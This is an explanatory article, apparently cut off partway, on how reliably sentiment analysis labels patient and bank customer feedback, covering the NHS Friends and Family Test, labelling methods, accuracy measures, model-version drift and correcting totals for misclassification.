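# Sentiment analysis of customer and patient feedback in banking and healthcare: how reliable it is, whom it represents, and the risks of acting on it

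## What is sentiment analysis of feedback, and what do banks and hospitals use it for?

Sentiment analysis, also called opinion mining, uses software to label text or speech by the attitude it expresses, usually as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. It is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. *Sentiment analysis in public health* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xie and Xiao, 2025), a review of 83 studies, describes it as a tool for identifying, extracting and analysing subjective information in text. Shops apply it to product reviews, and public health researchers apply it to posts about vaccines. Banks and hospitals apply it to feedback from their customers and patients, mostly because there is too much for staff to read.

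The label describes the wording of a comment, not the quality of the service. A patient can write a furious comment after good treatment, or thank staff warmly without knowing that they made a mistake.

A patient leaving hospital might write, "The nurses were wonderful, but I waited five hours for a bed and nobody told me why." The fair label for the whole comment is "mixed", but if a system has only "positive" and "negative", either label leaves out half of what the patient said. Aspect-based sentiment analysis avoids this by labelling the attitude towards each thing mentioned: positive for the nurses, negative for the wait and for the lack of explanation. A manager can act on these labels because different people are responsible for each issue.

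Suppose a bank customer writes, "Third time this month the app has logged me out halfway through a payment. Great work." The only emotional words are the last two, and they are sarcastic. The first sentence states a fact, and a human reader takes it as a complaint only because people expect a payment app to let them finish a payment. Software that counts pleasant and unpleasant words would probably label this comment positive.

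### Where the words come from

Feedback can be solicited, meaning the organisation asked for it, as with a survey, or unsolicited, meaning people volunteered it, as with an online review or a complaint. The two attract different people in different moods. They also differ in whether the organisation can tell who gave the feedback, which greatly affects what it can do next.

| Source | Did the organisation ask? | Does it know who is speaking? |
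|---|---|---|
| Survey with a comment box | Yes | Depends on the survey |
| Review site | Usually not | Rarely |
| App-store review | Sometimes, through a prompt inside the app | Rarely |
| Complaint | No | Yes, as a rule |
| Social media post | No | Sometimes, from the account name |
| Recorded call | No | Usually |

Recorded calls fit the scheme badly because someone who calls a bank about a lost card is not giving feedback. The bank records the call, and software later identifies the caller's attitude from a transcript or from the sound of the voice. Analyzing the voice is a form of emotion recognition, which uses software to infer a person's emotional state.

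Complaints are the most formal source. Every NHS organisation in England must operate a complaints procedure set out in law, and NHS England counts the written complaints each year, most recently in *Data on Written Complaints in the NHS, 2025-26* (2026). Researchers favour social media, which supplied most of the data in the health studies that Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues reviewed. So a lot of the published work on method deals with public posts, while the feedback that hospital managers receive consists largely of survey comments.

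Two scores often used in this field don't come from sentiment analysis. The first comes from HCAHPS (the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems), the standard US survey of hospital patients. Hospitals or their contractors send it to a random sample of adults after discharge, and the results affect how much Medicare, the federal health insurer for older and disabled people, pays each hospital. The standard questions are tick-box, so software has text to label only if a hospital adds its own comment question.

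The other is the Net Promoter Score, which the consultant Fred Reichheld introduced in 2003. Many companies, including banks, use it to track customer loyalty. Customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the company. Those who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", those who answer 0 to 6 are "detractors", and the score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it can range from −100 to +100. A company with 50% promoters and 20% detractors scores 30, and so does one with 30% promoters and no detractors. This is one reason companies put a comment box after the rating.

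### The Friends and Family Test

The largest collection of patient comments comes from the NHS Friends and Family Test (FFT), which grew out of the Net Promoter Score. In 2012 a nursing advisory group, the Nursing Quality Care Forum, urged the British government to adopt a simple and regular feedback question across the NHS. The Prime Minister, David Cameron, announced the FFT that May, partly to "identify the best performing hospitals in England". Patients said how likely they were to recommend the service to friends and family who needed similar care. Inpatient wards and emergency departments began using the test in April 2013, and by April 2015 it covered all services (Potter, King and Graham, 2025, *Making the NHS Friends and Family Test ‘fit for the future’*).

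For the first year, the NHS published a net score, the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. Patients who answered "extremely likely" were promoters, those who answered "likely" counted as neither, and those who gave a less favourable answer were detractors. If 100 patients on a ward answered, 60 of them "extremely likely", 30 "likely" and 10 something less favourable, the net score was 60 minus 10, or 50. In 2014 the NHS switched to the percentage who would recommend the service, which included both "extremely likely" and "likely", so the same 100 answers gave 90.

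NHS England replaced the Friends and Family Test question from April 2020, after a review in 2018 and 2019. *Using the Friends and Family Test to improve patient experience*, the guidance that brought in the change, words the new question as "Overall, how was your experience of our service?" Patients choose from "very good", "good", "neither good nor poor", "poor", "very poor" and "don't know". Hospitals must also include at least one open question, which they may write themselves. The guidance describes the free text as potentially the most important element for improving care. NHS England suggests two open questions, one about why patients gave their answer and one about "anything that we could have done better".

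That freedom affects the text the software receives. A contented patient who answers the second question will write something that looks like criticism, because the question invited it.

The test is anonymous, and patients can use it at any point in their care and as often as they like. Because one person can respond many times, the NHS no longer publishes response rates. It still publishes the numbers of responses and eligible patients, but dividing one by the other would not show what share of patients took part. Only some patients leave a comment. NHS England also states in its guidance that the numerical results are not comparable between organisations, so the test in effect no longer serves Cameron's original purpose. It refers anyone who wants to compare hospitals to the national surveys, which often use representative samples.

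The test had gathered 75 million pieces of feedback by the end of 2019 and was adding about 1.3 million a month, according to *Leveraging AI to Drive Timely Improvements in Patient Experience Feedback* (Khanbhai, Carenzo and colleagues, 2025). Potter and colleagues estimate that collecting this feedback costs the 205 NHS trusts in England (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) between £10 million and £16 million a year, not counting staff time.

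Analysis of feedback has lagged well behind collection. Khanbhai and colleagues recruited nine trusts to try out a comment classifier, a model that assigns each comment to one of a fixed set of labels. None of them already had an automated way to analyse comments. The team had chosen them partly for their digital readiness, so the typical trust was probably no further along.

The ratings carry little information. Potter and colleagues report that more than 90% of them are positive across most services, and when nearly every ward scores above 90%, the differences show in the comments. They recommend keeping the test in a reformed version and exploring AI for the comments, with national coordination of any tool. All three work for Picker, a charity that helps NHS providers run the test, so they have an interest in its survival, but the case for reading the comments does not depend on their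 recommendation.

### What hospitals do with the labels

The classifier in the nine English trusts gives each comment a theme as well as a sentiment. Most of the ten themes, such as emotional support and physical comfort, come from a national framework of what matters to patients. Ward teams can then see what people praise or criticise without reading every comment.

In *Transforming Patient Feedback Into Actionable Insights Through Natural Language Processing*, Shankar and Yip analysed 126,134 feedback entries from 2023 at Alexandra Hospital in Singapore. Of these, 92,578 contained a comment, on average about 17 words long. A free program, TextBlob, scored each comment from −1 to +1. The researchers counted scores above 0.1 as positive, scores below −0.1 as negative and the rest as neutral. By this measure, 68.8% of the comments were positive, 25.4% neutral and 5.8% negative.

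They also scored particular aspects of care. Nurses' attitude scored highest, at 0.65, and waiting time lowest, at −0.42, with the clarity of bills next lowest, at −0.28. The hospital then introduced text-message alerts so that patients could leave the waiting area, redesigned its bills and began giving cost estimates before procedures. Shankar and Yip report that complaints about billing fell by 23% afterwards. They had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could account for some of the drop.

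A separate classifier in the same study sorted the comments by purpose and labelled 17,405 of them as complaints, more than three times the 5,378 that TextBlob had labelled negative. If the second classifier was right, at least 12,000 complaints had a neutral or positive sentiment label, and a manager who read only the comments labelled negative would have missed most of the complaints. Some of this mismatch is natural, since people often complain politely, and some of it may be error.

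Some uses of sentiment analysis concern patient safety rather than comfort or convenience. *How AI is Helping Healthcare Leaders Translate Patient Experience Data into Action* (White, 2026) describes how Tennessee Orthopaedic Alliance, a US clinic group, runs it on survey text to catch threats to patients early. White is the group's director of communications, so the article is good evidence of what the clinics are trying to do but weaker evidence that it works.

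### What banks do with them

Banks publish less, and what they publish tends to be about sorting feedback and handling it faster. NatWest Group, one of the largest UK banks, says it deployed 24 new AI models in the first half of 2025, for tasks that include categorising retail customers' complaints and drafting letters to customers. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow’s banking through technology* reports that automated call summaries and simpler complaint responses together saved more than 70,000 staff hours in the bank's retail business. An event notice from The Data Lab, a Scottish innovation centre, advertises a webinar in which NatWest's head of AI and data science innovation describes a large retail complaints operation where AI summarises cases, generates insight and supports decisions.

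OCBC, a Singaporean bank, brought AI into its customer service centre in late 2024. The Straits Times' *AI simplifies OCBC employees' customer service tasks, increases productivity* (2026) describes one service manager whose team handles feedback from emails, social media and phone calls. The tools pick out problems as they arise and pass them to the right department, and she saves around 20 working hours a month. The newspaper also reports that calls have fallen to a fifth of their earlier level. Better sorting of feedback may not be the only cause of such a large drop, since many banks have been moving enquiries to chatbots and apps over the same period.

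Neither bank calls any of this sentiment analysis. Sorting complaints by topic is a different task from judging their tone, although one model can do both from the same messages. There is therefore less public evidence on scoring attitudes in banking than in hospitals.

Regulators' surveys show little about how banks use sentiment analysis, because their categories are broad. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms surveyed by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers. Three quarters already used AI, and 36% expected to start using it for customer support, a category that includes chatbots, within three years. Data bias and representativeness, meaning whether the data resemble the people a firm serves, ranked among the five risks that firms rated highest. Jakubowski's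 *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reported in October that adoption had reached 86% in the next survey. Worldwide, 74% of the industry respondents to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) used AI for customer support, the most common customer-facing use.

The FCA is also helping firms test AI systems before and during deployment. NatWest, Monzo and Santander are in the first group, according to MPA's *FCA streamlines complaints reporting for firms*, and the programme covers complaints handling, among other uses.

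### Decisions about a service, decisions about a person

Feedback can inform decisions about a service or about an individual. Decisions about a service include a hospital adding receptionists because comments about the front desk have become more negative, a bank fixing its log-in screen, or an insurer tying part of a hospital's payment to its survey results. Decisions about an individual include which unhappy customer to call back, whose complaint to handle first, and which patient a nurse should call. Budapest Bank in Hungary, for example, used software to infer callers' emotions from recordings and rank whom to call back, until the data protection authority fined it.

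The same labelling errors affect decisions about a service and follow-up with individuals very differently. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are negative, and the software labels 50 of those positive and 50 positive comments negative. It still counts 200 negative comments, so a manager deciding about staffing has the right figure. But the call-back list leaves out a quarter of the unhappy people and includes 50 satisfied ones. Errors harm decisions about a service when they mostly go in one direction on one ward or for one group of patients, because then they do not cancel out.

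The source of the feedback also limits how it can be used. Staff can use an anonymous FFT comment to change how a ward runs, but they can phone only patients who left their names. Complaints and recorded calls identify a person, so they are better suited to decisions about individuals, but they also carry greater privacy risks.

Whichever kind of decision it is, there are three steps between someone's experience and the organisation's response. The person comments, the software labels the comment, and staff act on the label. Suppose a hospital cuts its evening reception staff because evening comments look fine. Patients who gave up and went home may never have commented, or they may have commented in flat, factual language that the software marked neutral. Or the labels may have been right, but the comments were about the doctors, not reception. The hospital would see the same reassuring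 chart in all three cases. Labelling is the easiest step to check, because people can read a sample of the comments and count how often they disagree with the software.

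## How does a model score a comment, and how often is it right?

Most people would label a patient comment such as "The nurses were wonderful but I waited nine hours" as mixed. Software may label it differently, and its label depends largely on whether it uses a word list, a classifier trained on word counts, a fine-tuned model or a zero-shot large language model.

### Four ways to label one comment

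The simplest method uses a word list. Its makers mark thousands of words in advance as pleasant or unpleasant, and a program adds up the marks in each comment. In a comment about a nine-hour wait, "wonderful" scores +1 and "waited", "nine" and "hours" each score 0, so the total is +1 and the program labels the comment positive.

A word list gives each word a fixed score, but whether a word is good or bad depends on the subject. Kazmaier and van Vuuren (2020), in *Sentiment analysis of unstructured customer feedback for a retail bank*, point out that a long battery life is good and a long queue is bad. Words for illness cause the same problem in hospital feedback. Cheese, Bichoo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Explore Patient Perspectives on AI Avatars*, tried VADER, a popular word list built for social media posts, on 98 comments that breast cancer patients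 had written about an information video. They found its labels unreliable, probably because the list treats words like "cancer" and "disease" as negative. A patient who thanked the hospital for explaining her cancer treatment would get a lower score for naming her illness. The team switched to a language model pretrained on 124 million tweets and judged it reliable. They assessed both tools by reading the output, without measuring accuracy.

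A classifier trained on word counts learns from comments that people have labeled by hand. It turns each comment into a bag of words, which is a tally of the words that ignores their order, and works out which words go with which label. Because order is ignored, "The wait was short, not painful" and "The wait was painful, not short" produce the same tally.

Many of these classifiers then give rare words more weight, with a formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

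weight = (times the word appears in the comment ÷ words in the comment) × log(all comments ÷ comments containing the word)

The comment about the nurses has nine words. If 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 comments contain "waited", its weight is 1/9 × ln 10, or about 0.26. If 9,000 contain "the", its weight is about 0.01. Naive Bayes, a common classifier, combines the odds of finding each word under each label. Another, the support vector machine, finds the boundary that best separates the labelled examples. With either one, "wonderful" pushes the comment towards positive, "waited" and "hours" push it towards negative, and the comment tends to get the label with the stronger push. This method has trouble with the label "mixed" because hardly any single word signals it. The best candidate is "but", which many programs delete along with other common words before counting. Kazmaier and van Vuuren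 kept "but", "no" and "not" because such words can mark a change of attitude.

A fine-tuned model starts as a language model trained on a large amount of general text. In that training, developers hide some of the words and the model learns to predict them from the words around them. The model therefore represents a word differently depending on its neighbours, such as "long" in "long queue" and "long battery life". Researchers then train it further on comments that people have labelled. If enough of those comments praise the staff and then describe a delay, the model can learn to label that combination "mixed".

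A zero-shot large language model needs no labelled comments, only an instruction such as "label this comment positive, negative, neutral or mixed". The instruction determines which answers are possible. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) asked three leading models to answer with one word, either positive or negative. No model could label the comment about the nurses correctly under that instruction.

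### Splitting a mixed comment into its parts

Aspect-based sentiment analysis avoids this problem by recording each opinion in a comment separately. Kazmaier and van Vuuren use a standard definition in which an opinion has five parts: the thing being judged, the aspect of it, the attitude, the person who holds it and the time. By this definition, the comment about the nurses contains two opinions about one visit.

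Hospitals can do a rough version of this by splitting comments into pieces. Khanbhai and colleagues added a splitting tool to their classifier for Friends and Family Test comments after mental health and community services found that their patients wrote at length. The classifier gives each piece its own theme and sentiment. By default, each piece is at most 75 characters long. The comment about the nurses has only 49, so it would stay whole unless the trust also set the software to split at words such as "but".

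Cutting solves only part of the problem. "I waited nine hours" contains no emotional word, so a word list would label it neutral. The software also has to identify the theme, which is harder than identifying the sentiment. At the community and mental health trust in the FFT study, the finished classifier chose the right theme for 76% of comments and the right sentiment for 82%. If the two kinds of error are independent, it got both right for about 62% of comments.

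### What counts as a right answer

Researchers can't look up what a patient really felt, so they compare the software's labels with human ones. Two or more people label the same comments independently. The less they agree, the less an accuracy figure can mean, because a model can't match both labels when they differ.

Simple agreement flatters the labellers when one label is common. Suppose two people each call 90% of comments positive and 10% negative. Even if they labelled at random they would agree on 82% of comments (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes this element of luck:

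kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 91% of the comments, kappa would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values above 0.8 are conventionally called almost perfect agreement.

People disagree more often about whether a sentence expresses an attitude than about whether that attitude is positive or negative. In *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026), two people labelled sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. They chose opposite directions for only 2.4% of the 4,943 sentences on which both gave a definite answer. But they agreed on positive, neutral or negative only 65.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47, because one of them used "neutral" far more than the other. Kazmaier and van Vuuren's labellers agreed on 81.8% of a bank's customer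 messages at the first attempt.

Training and rules improve agreement. Norman, Storset and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting survey and online patient experience comments in general practice*, gave their labellers a detailed guideline, met weekly to settle hard cases and reached kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. High agreement shows that people can apply the guideline consistently. A hospital with different rules, for instance on whether a polite suggestion is negative, would get different "right" answers from the same comments. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, note that such judgements often have no single correct answer.

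With human labels in hand, the obvious measure is accuracy, the share of comments the model labels correctly. It is a poor guide when few comments are negative. Take 1,000 comments of which 100 are negative:

| | Model labels negative | Model gives another label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 truly negative comments | 80 | 20 |
| 900 other comments | 90 | 810 |

The model's sensitivity is 80%, because it caught 80 of the 100 negative comments. Its specificity is 90%, because it correctly labelled 810 of the other 900 as not negative. Its accuracy is 89%, but a program that never labelled anything negative would be 90% accurate and miss all 100 negative comments.

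The F1 score exposes a program like that. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the model's negative labels that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Precision here is 80 out of 170, or 47%, so F1 is 0.59. Researchers usually average the F1 scores for each label, which gives a rare label as much influence as a common one. F1 also depends on the mix of comments. If 300 of the 1,000 comments were negative, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have an F1 of 0.79, so F1 scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

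### Patient comments

Norman and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests on patient feedback. They labelled 2,178 comments from two Norwegian surveys, 1,142 from patients of general practitioners (family doctors) and 1,036 from people who had stayed in specialist mental health units. Each comment was positive, negative, mixed or neutral. They trained on 80% of the comments, used 10% to adjust the models and kept the last 10% for the test. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, on the comments about family doctors:

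| Method | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model (NorBERT3) | 93 | 90 | 84 | 78 | 86 |
| Zero-shot model (NorMistral, 11 billion parameters) | 80 | 84 | 86 | 7 | 64 |
| Support vector machine | 77 | 67 | 43 | 46 | 58 |
| Naive Bayes | 85 | 68 | 0 | 56 | 52 |

On mixed comments the zero-shot model scored only 7, so it would very probably have mislabelled the comment about the nurses. The test set held only about 115 comments, so the score for each rare label depends on only a few. The gap between the fine-tuned model and the other models is too wide to be explained by the small test set.

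The zero-shot result is weak evidence about large language models in general. Privacy rules barred the team from sending patients' comments to an outside company, so they tested a Norwegian model small enough to run on their own secure computers. A hospital under the same rules would also be limited to models it can run itself, even if commercial models perform better.

The team then applied the fine-tuned model to 76,521 reviews on Legelisten.no, a Norwegian site where patients rate doctors. In a random sample of 200 reviews its average F1 was 92, but that sample contained no neutral comments. In a second sample, with 50 comments from each category, the average fell to 73, and the F1 for neutral comments was 44. The low neutral score hardly matters on the review site, where neutral comments are very rare (69 in the whole collection). It matters more for surveys, where patients often just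 state a fact.

Ready-made commercial tools are also weak in the middle of the scale. *Assessing the reliability of automatic sentiment analysis tools* (Byrne, O'Malley and colleagues, 2021) compared tools from Amazon, Google and MonkeyLearn with three human readers on 270 reviews of NHS dental practices. Agreement with the readers' joint verdict, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for Amazon, 0.71 for Google and 0.73 for MonkeyLearn, compared with 0.84 among the readers themselves. These figures are fairly high because more than 80% of the reviews were plainly positive. On neutral and mixed reviews, Amazon's tool did little better than chance, with kappas of 0.15 and 0.19. The readers were also much less sure about these reviews, so some of the tool's poor performance reflects the difficulty of the task.

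Byrne and colleagues then looked at why Amazon's tool and the readers differed. In 16 cases the tool misclassified emotional words in context. For example, it labelled a parent's grateful account of a frightened daughter's extractions negative. In seven cases a patient praised the dentist in flat language and the tool labelled the comment neutral. The other ten comments contained conflicting attitudes. The researchers give the example of a patient who complains about a wait and then praises the care highly, which the tool might label negative. So on a comment like the one about the nurses, Amazon's tool and a word list could make opposite mistakes.

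The FFT classifier shows what happens when a model moves to a new setting. Khanbhai and colleagues had developed it, a support vector machine trained on word counts, on comments from adult inpatients in London. In the first five trusts they labelled 500 comments from each and compared the classifier's sentiment labels before and after adding local examples:

| Type of service | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
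|---|---|---|
| Acute and inpatient, two trusts | 87% and 87% | 91% and 94% |
| Community and mental health | 76% | 82% |
| Children's services | 72% | 82% |
| General practice or community | 69% | 80% |

People who write about a child's stay or a community nurse use different words from adult inpatients, and a word-count model ignores words that weren't in its training examples. For the last four trusts, all of them acute and inpatient services, the team added no new examples and reports only that accuracy passed its 75% threshold. That threshold is low for feedback as positive as the FFT's, because a program that always answered "positive" might reach it on a typical set of comments.

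Three of the trusts also found that the classifier mislabelled comments containing "nothing", "everything" and "OK". Part of the problem is probably that the team had pooled its training comments from two questions, "What did we do well?" and "What could we do better?". "Nothing" is harsh criticism in answer to the first question but high praise in answer to the second. A model needs the question to interpret a short answer, and a large language model can take both in the same prompt.

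### Bank customers' comments

Kazmaier and van Vuuren studied text messages to a South African bank with more than six million customers. The bank asked people who had visited a branch to rate the visit from 1 (great) to 3 (bad), and asked anyone who answered 2 or 3 to explain. A vendor's software then scored the explanations. The bank's data team doubted the scores, so the researchers had people label 2,500 messages. About 73% were negative, 16% neutral and 11% positive. The positive messages came mostly from customers who had read the scale backwards.

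The vendor's software was right 59% of the time, whereas labelling every message negative would have been right 73% of the time. Word lists did worse than the software. Models that the researchers trained on the bank's own messages were right 82% to 85% of the time.

Amirkhalili and Wong (2025), in *Banking on Feedback*, found the same order in more than 100,000 app-store reviews of five Canadian banks' apps:

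| Method | South African bank | Canadian apps, Apple | Canadian apps, Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 39–48% | 24–33% | 26–33% |
| Vendor's software | 59% | not tested | not tested |
| Naive Bayes, trained on the reviews | 82% | 67% | 77% |
| Neural network (LSTM), trained on the reviews | 83% | 82% | 76% |

The Canadian figures are weaker evidence because nobody labelled the text of the reviews. Amirkhalili and Wong instead derived the labels from star ratings, counting a review well above the average rating as positive, one well below it as negative and anything between as neutral. Only the trained models, not the word lists, learned to predict these labels. One of the lists was TextBlob, which Alexandra Hospital in Singapore used on its patients' comments. The bank study treated a wider band of TextBlob scores as neutral than the hospital did, so TextBlob's accuracy of 24% to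 26% there does not apply to the hospital's results. Even so, TextBlob labelled as positive a review that reported only that the app crashed.

Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested a large language model. They show that a tool that works well on one kind of text can fail on another. VADER reached 96% accuracy on social media posts in its developers' tests, but it was among the word lists that scored below 50% on the bank's messages.

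### How well the leading models do now

GPT-4, an early, now outdated model, did nearly as well as people on patient interviews. *Analyzing patient perspectives with large language models* (Kornblith, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared it with three reviewers on 123 answers from interviews about emergency research on children. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 between GPT-4 and the reviewers' average, and 0.78 to 0.92 between the reviewers. GPT-4 and a reviewer gave opposite labels in 4.7% of scores, and GPT-4 chose "very positive" and "very negative" far more often than the reviewers did.

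Newer models have closed much of that gap on clear-cut text. In February 2026 Rajiv and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 500 Amazon product reviews in French and 500 in Japanese, half of them positive and half negative by star rating. Without being given any labelled examples, all three models classified 95% to 97% of the reviews correctly in each language.

Nearly all of their mistakes in French were positive reviews classed as negative. Each model caught 248 of the 250 negative reviews, a sensitivity of 99.2%, but misclassified 14 to 21 of the 250 positive ones. Between 67% and 79% of the misclassified reviews contained words such as "but", "problem" or "unfortunately". They came from satisfied customers who mentioned a fault. Since the test left out three-star reviews, it included fewer reviews from half-satisfied customers than real feedback does, so specificity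 on real feedback is probably lower.

Baral and colleagues' Nepali benchmark directly compares the methods on text with a neutral label. With three labels, three commercial models (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had average F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.90. The best fine-tuned model, trained on 2,235 labelled sentences, was statistically tied with them at 0.88, and the best word-count classifier scored 0.77. On a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.84 and no fine-tuned model passed 0.74, mainly because very few of the training sentences were strongly negative or strongly positive. The benchmark keeps only sentences whose direction both labellers agreed on, so every method would score lower on everyday text.

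Fine-tuning's advantage in the Norwegian study was therefore over a small model. A bank that is allowed to send its messages to a leading model can probably match a fine-tuned one without labelling thousands of comments for training. It still has to label some to check this on its own messages, because scores vary too much between datasets. In the tests collected in *HUME* (2025), which compares models with human labellers, GPT-5 scored 100 on one set of English sentiment texts where people scored 77.5, and 69 on a set of tweets where people scored 84. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 93.6 on the Financial PhraseBank, with open models close behind, but that standard test set consists of sentences from financial news, which have little in common with a complaint about a blocked card.

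Agreement figures can overstate a model's accuracy when people check its labels instead of labelling the text themselves. *What Users Say About Reimbursable Digital Therapeutics in Germany* reports that GPT-4o's labels for thousands of statements from German health-app reviews agreed with human-validated labels 99% of the time. But people produced the validated labels by checking GPT-4o's, and people tend to accept a label they are shown, so 99% is probably too high. The Norwegian and Nepali studies avoided this problem by having people label the text without seeing the model's answers.

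### Repeated runs and new versions

A word list gives the same comment the same label every time. Amazon's tool also gave the same labels when Byrne and colleagues ran their 270 reviews through it again two months later. Large language models usually generate answers with some randomness, and their makers replace them often, and either can change the label a comment gets.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), seven open models each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 studies ten times, with the randomness left on. Labels changed more often in the harder studies, and some models were much less stable than others. For some models, the texts whose labels changed tended to be those on which people also disagreed. A hospital could have its model label each comment several times and pass those whose labels change to staff, but only after checking that these tend to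 be the comments on which people disagree.

Stronger models can also give inconsistent answers when the question is hard. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered one question about a blood-glucose meter five times on the same day. Two runs gave opposite labels, and the other three said the answer could not be determined. Judging whether a comment is angry is usually easier, so sentiment labels should vary less.

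A change of model version can distort a chart more, because it can shift many labels in the same direction at once. The best 2026 evidence comes from tasks other than sentiment. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI peer review, found that under one prompt Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of a set of research papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Rewording the instructions changed either model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 79 points. For essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the harshness of the marks changed with each of five version updates. Agreement with human markers improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that individual labels also changed widely between versions when models judged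 whether documents were relevant to a search.

Deciding whether to accept a paper requires a threshold for quality, and a model's threshold can shift a long way without any change in how well it interprets the text. The line between "neutral" and "mildly negative" is also a threshold, so a new version of a model would be most likely to change a hospital's figures by moving that line.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that models hosted by outside companies may change without notice, and advises recording the version and the exact prompt. When language models compared companies' business models in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), OpenAI's versions gave the same pattern of answers, but Anthropic's and Google's differed significantly between versions. An organisation can check for such changes by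 keeping a fixed set of texts that people have labelled and running the model on it again after each update. Norman and colleagues ran a model themselves partly to control which version they used.

### What errors do to a total

Missed complaints and false alarms seldom cancel out exactly, and they distort the share of negative comments in a predictable way:

observed negative share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

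The share of comments that a model labels negative is the sum of the negative comments it catches and its false alarms. Suppose a clinic uses a model with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The clinic cuts its waiting times, and the true share of negative comments falls from 30% to 10%. The model labels 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%, of comments negative before the change, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%, after it. The first figure is almost exactly right because the missed complaints and the false alarms happen to nearly cancel. After the change, there are fewer complaints to miss and more other comments to mislabel. The true share fell by two thirds, but the model's figure fell by less than half.

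The chart also has a floor. If every patient were satisfied, this model would still report 10% negative.

Better models shrink the distortion but do not remove it. Rajiv and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 supply the sensitivity and specificity for the lower two rows:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True 30% appears as | True 10% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's model | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31% | 17% |
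| Claude Opus 4.6, Japanese reviews | 0.968 | 0.952 | 32% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, French reviews | 0.992 | 0.936 | 34% | 16% |

A model that classifies 96% of French reviews correctly still labels 16% of comments negative when the true share is 10%, because almost all its errors are comments wrongly labelled negative. For organisations with few complaints, specificity (the share of non-negative comments a model labels correctly) matters more than overall accuracy.

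Two well-known products can disagree by more than this on the same text. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Appraise Social Media Narratives on Breast Reduction Procedures* compares ChatGPT and Claude with two people on 1,299 comments under videos about breast reduction surgery. The two people labelled 9% and 11% of the comments negative, and their kappa was 0.90. Claude labelled 7% negative and ChatGPT 23%, and the kappa between them was 0.53. Even if ChatGPT caught every comment the people considered negative, it must have mislabelled about one in seven of the others. A clinic that switched from one product to the other could see its share of negative comments triple or fall by two-thirds with no change in what patients wrote.

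Rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the clinic's second figure, this gives (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.7 = 10%. For the first, it gives 0.21 ÷ 0.7 = 30%.

To make this correction, the clinic has to know the model's sensitivity and specificity, and an error in either makes the corrected figure wrong. If the specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the corrected figure would be 12.5%, and if it were 0.88, about 7%. To estimate a specificity of 0.9 to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, staff would have to read and label about 860 comments that are not negative. The correction occasionally gives an impossible answer. An observed share of 8%, for example, would imply a true share of about −3%, which means that the specificity is wrong for those comments.

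A model's accuracy figures also go out of date. If the supplier replaced the model and specificity fell from 0.9 to 0.85, a clinic whose true share stayed at 10% would see its reported share rise from 17% to 21.5%. Managers might then look for a fault in a service that had not changed. A newly opened ward or a reworded question can have the same effect, as the FFT trusts found when the classifier was used outside adult inpatient care.

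The correction fixes totals but does not identify the mislabelled comments, so it cannot improve a list of patients to call back. It also assumes that the model errs at the same rate for everyone whose comments go into the total. If the model mislabels comments from one group of patients more often than those from another, comparing the groups' corrected shares requires a separate labelled sample from each.

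## Does the model misread some people more than others?

It often does, and an overall accuracy figure can hide the difference. Suppose one group of patients writes 5% of a hospital's comments, and a model labels 60% of that group's comments correctly but 90% of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, and from that figure alone the hospital would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. A group looks more content than it is if the model misses its complaints, and hostile if the model mistakes its ordinary remarks for anger.

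### Where unequal errors come from

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors across all the labelled examples, so a group that supplies few examples has little influence on the result. A word-count classifier's training data may not include many of the words that group uses. Language models are trained on far more text, but most of the English in it is standard English.

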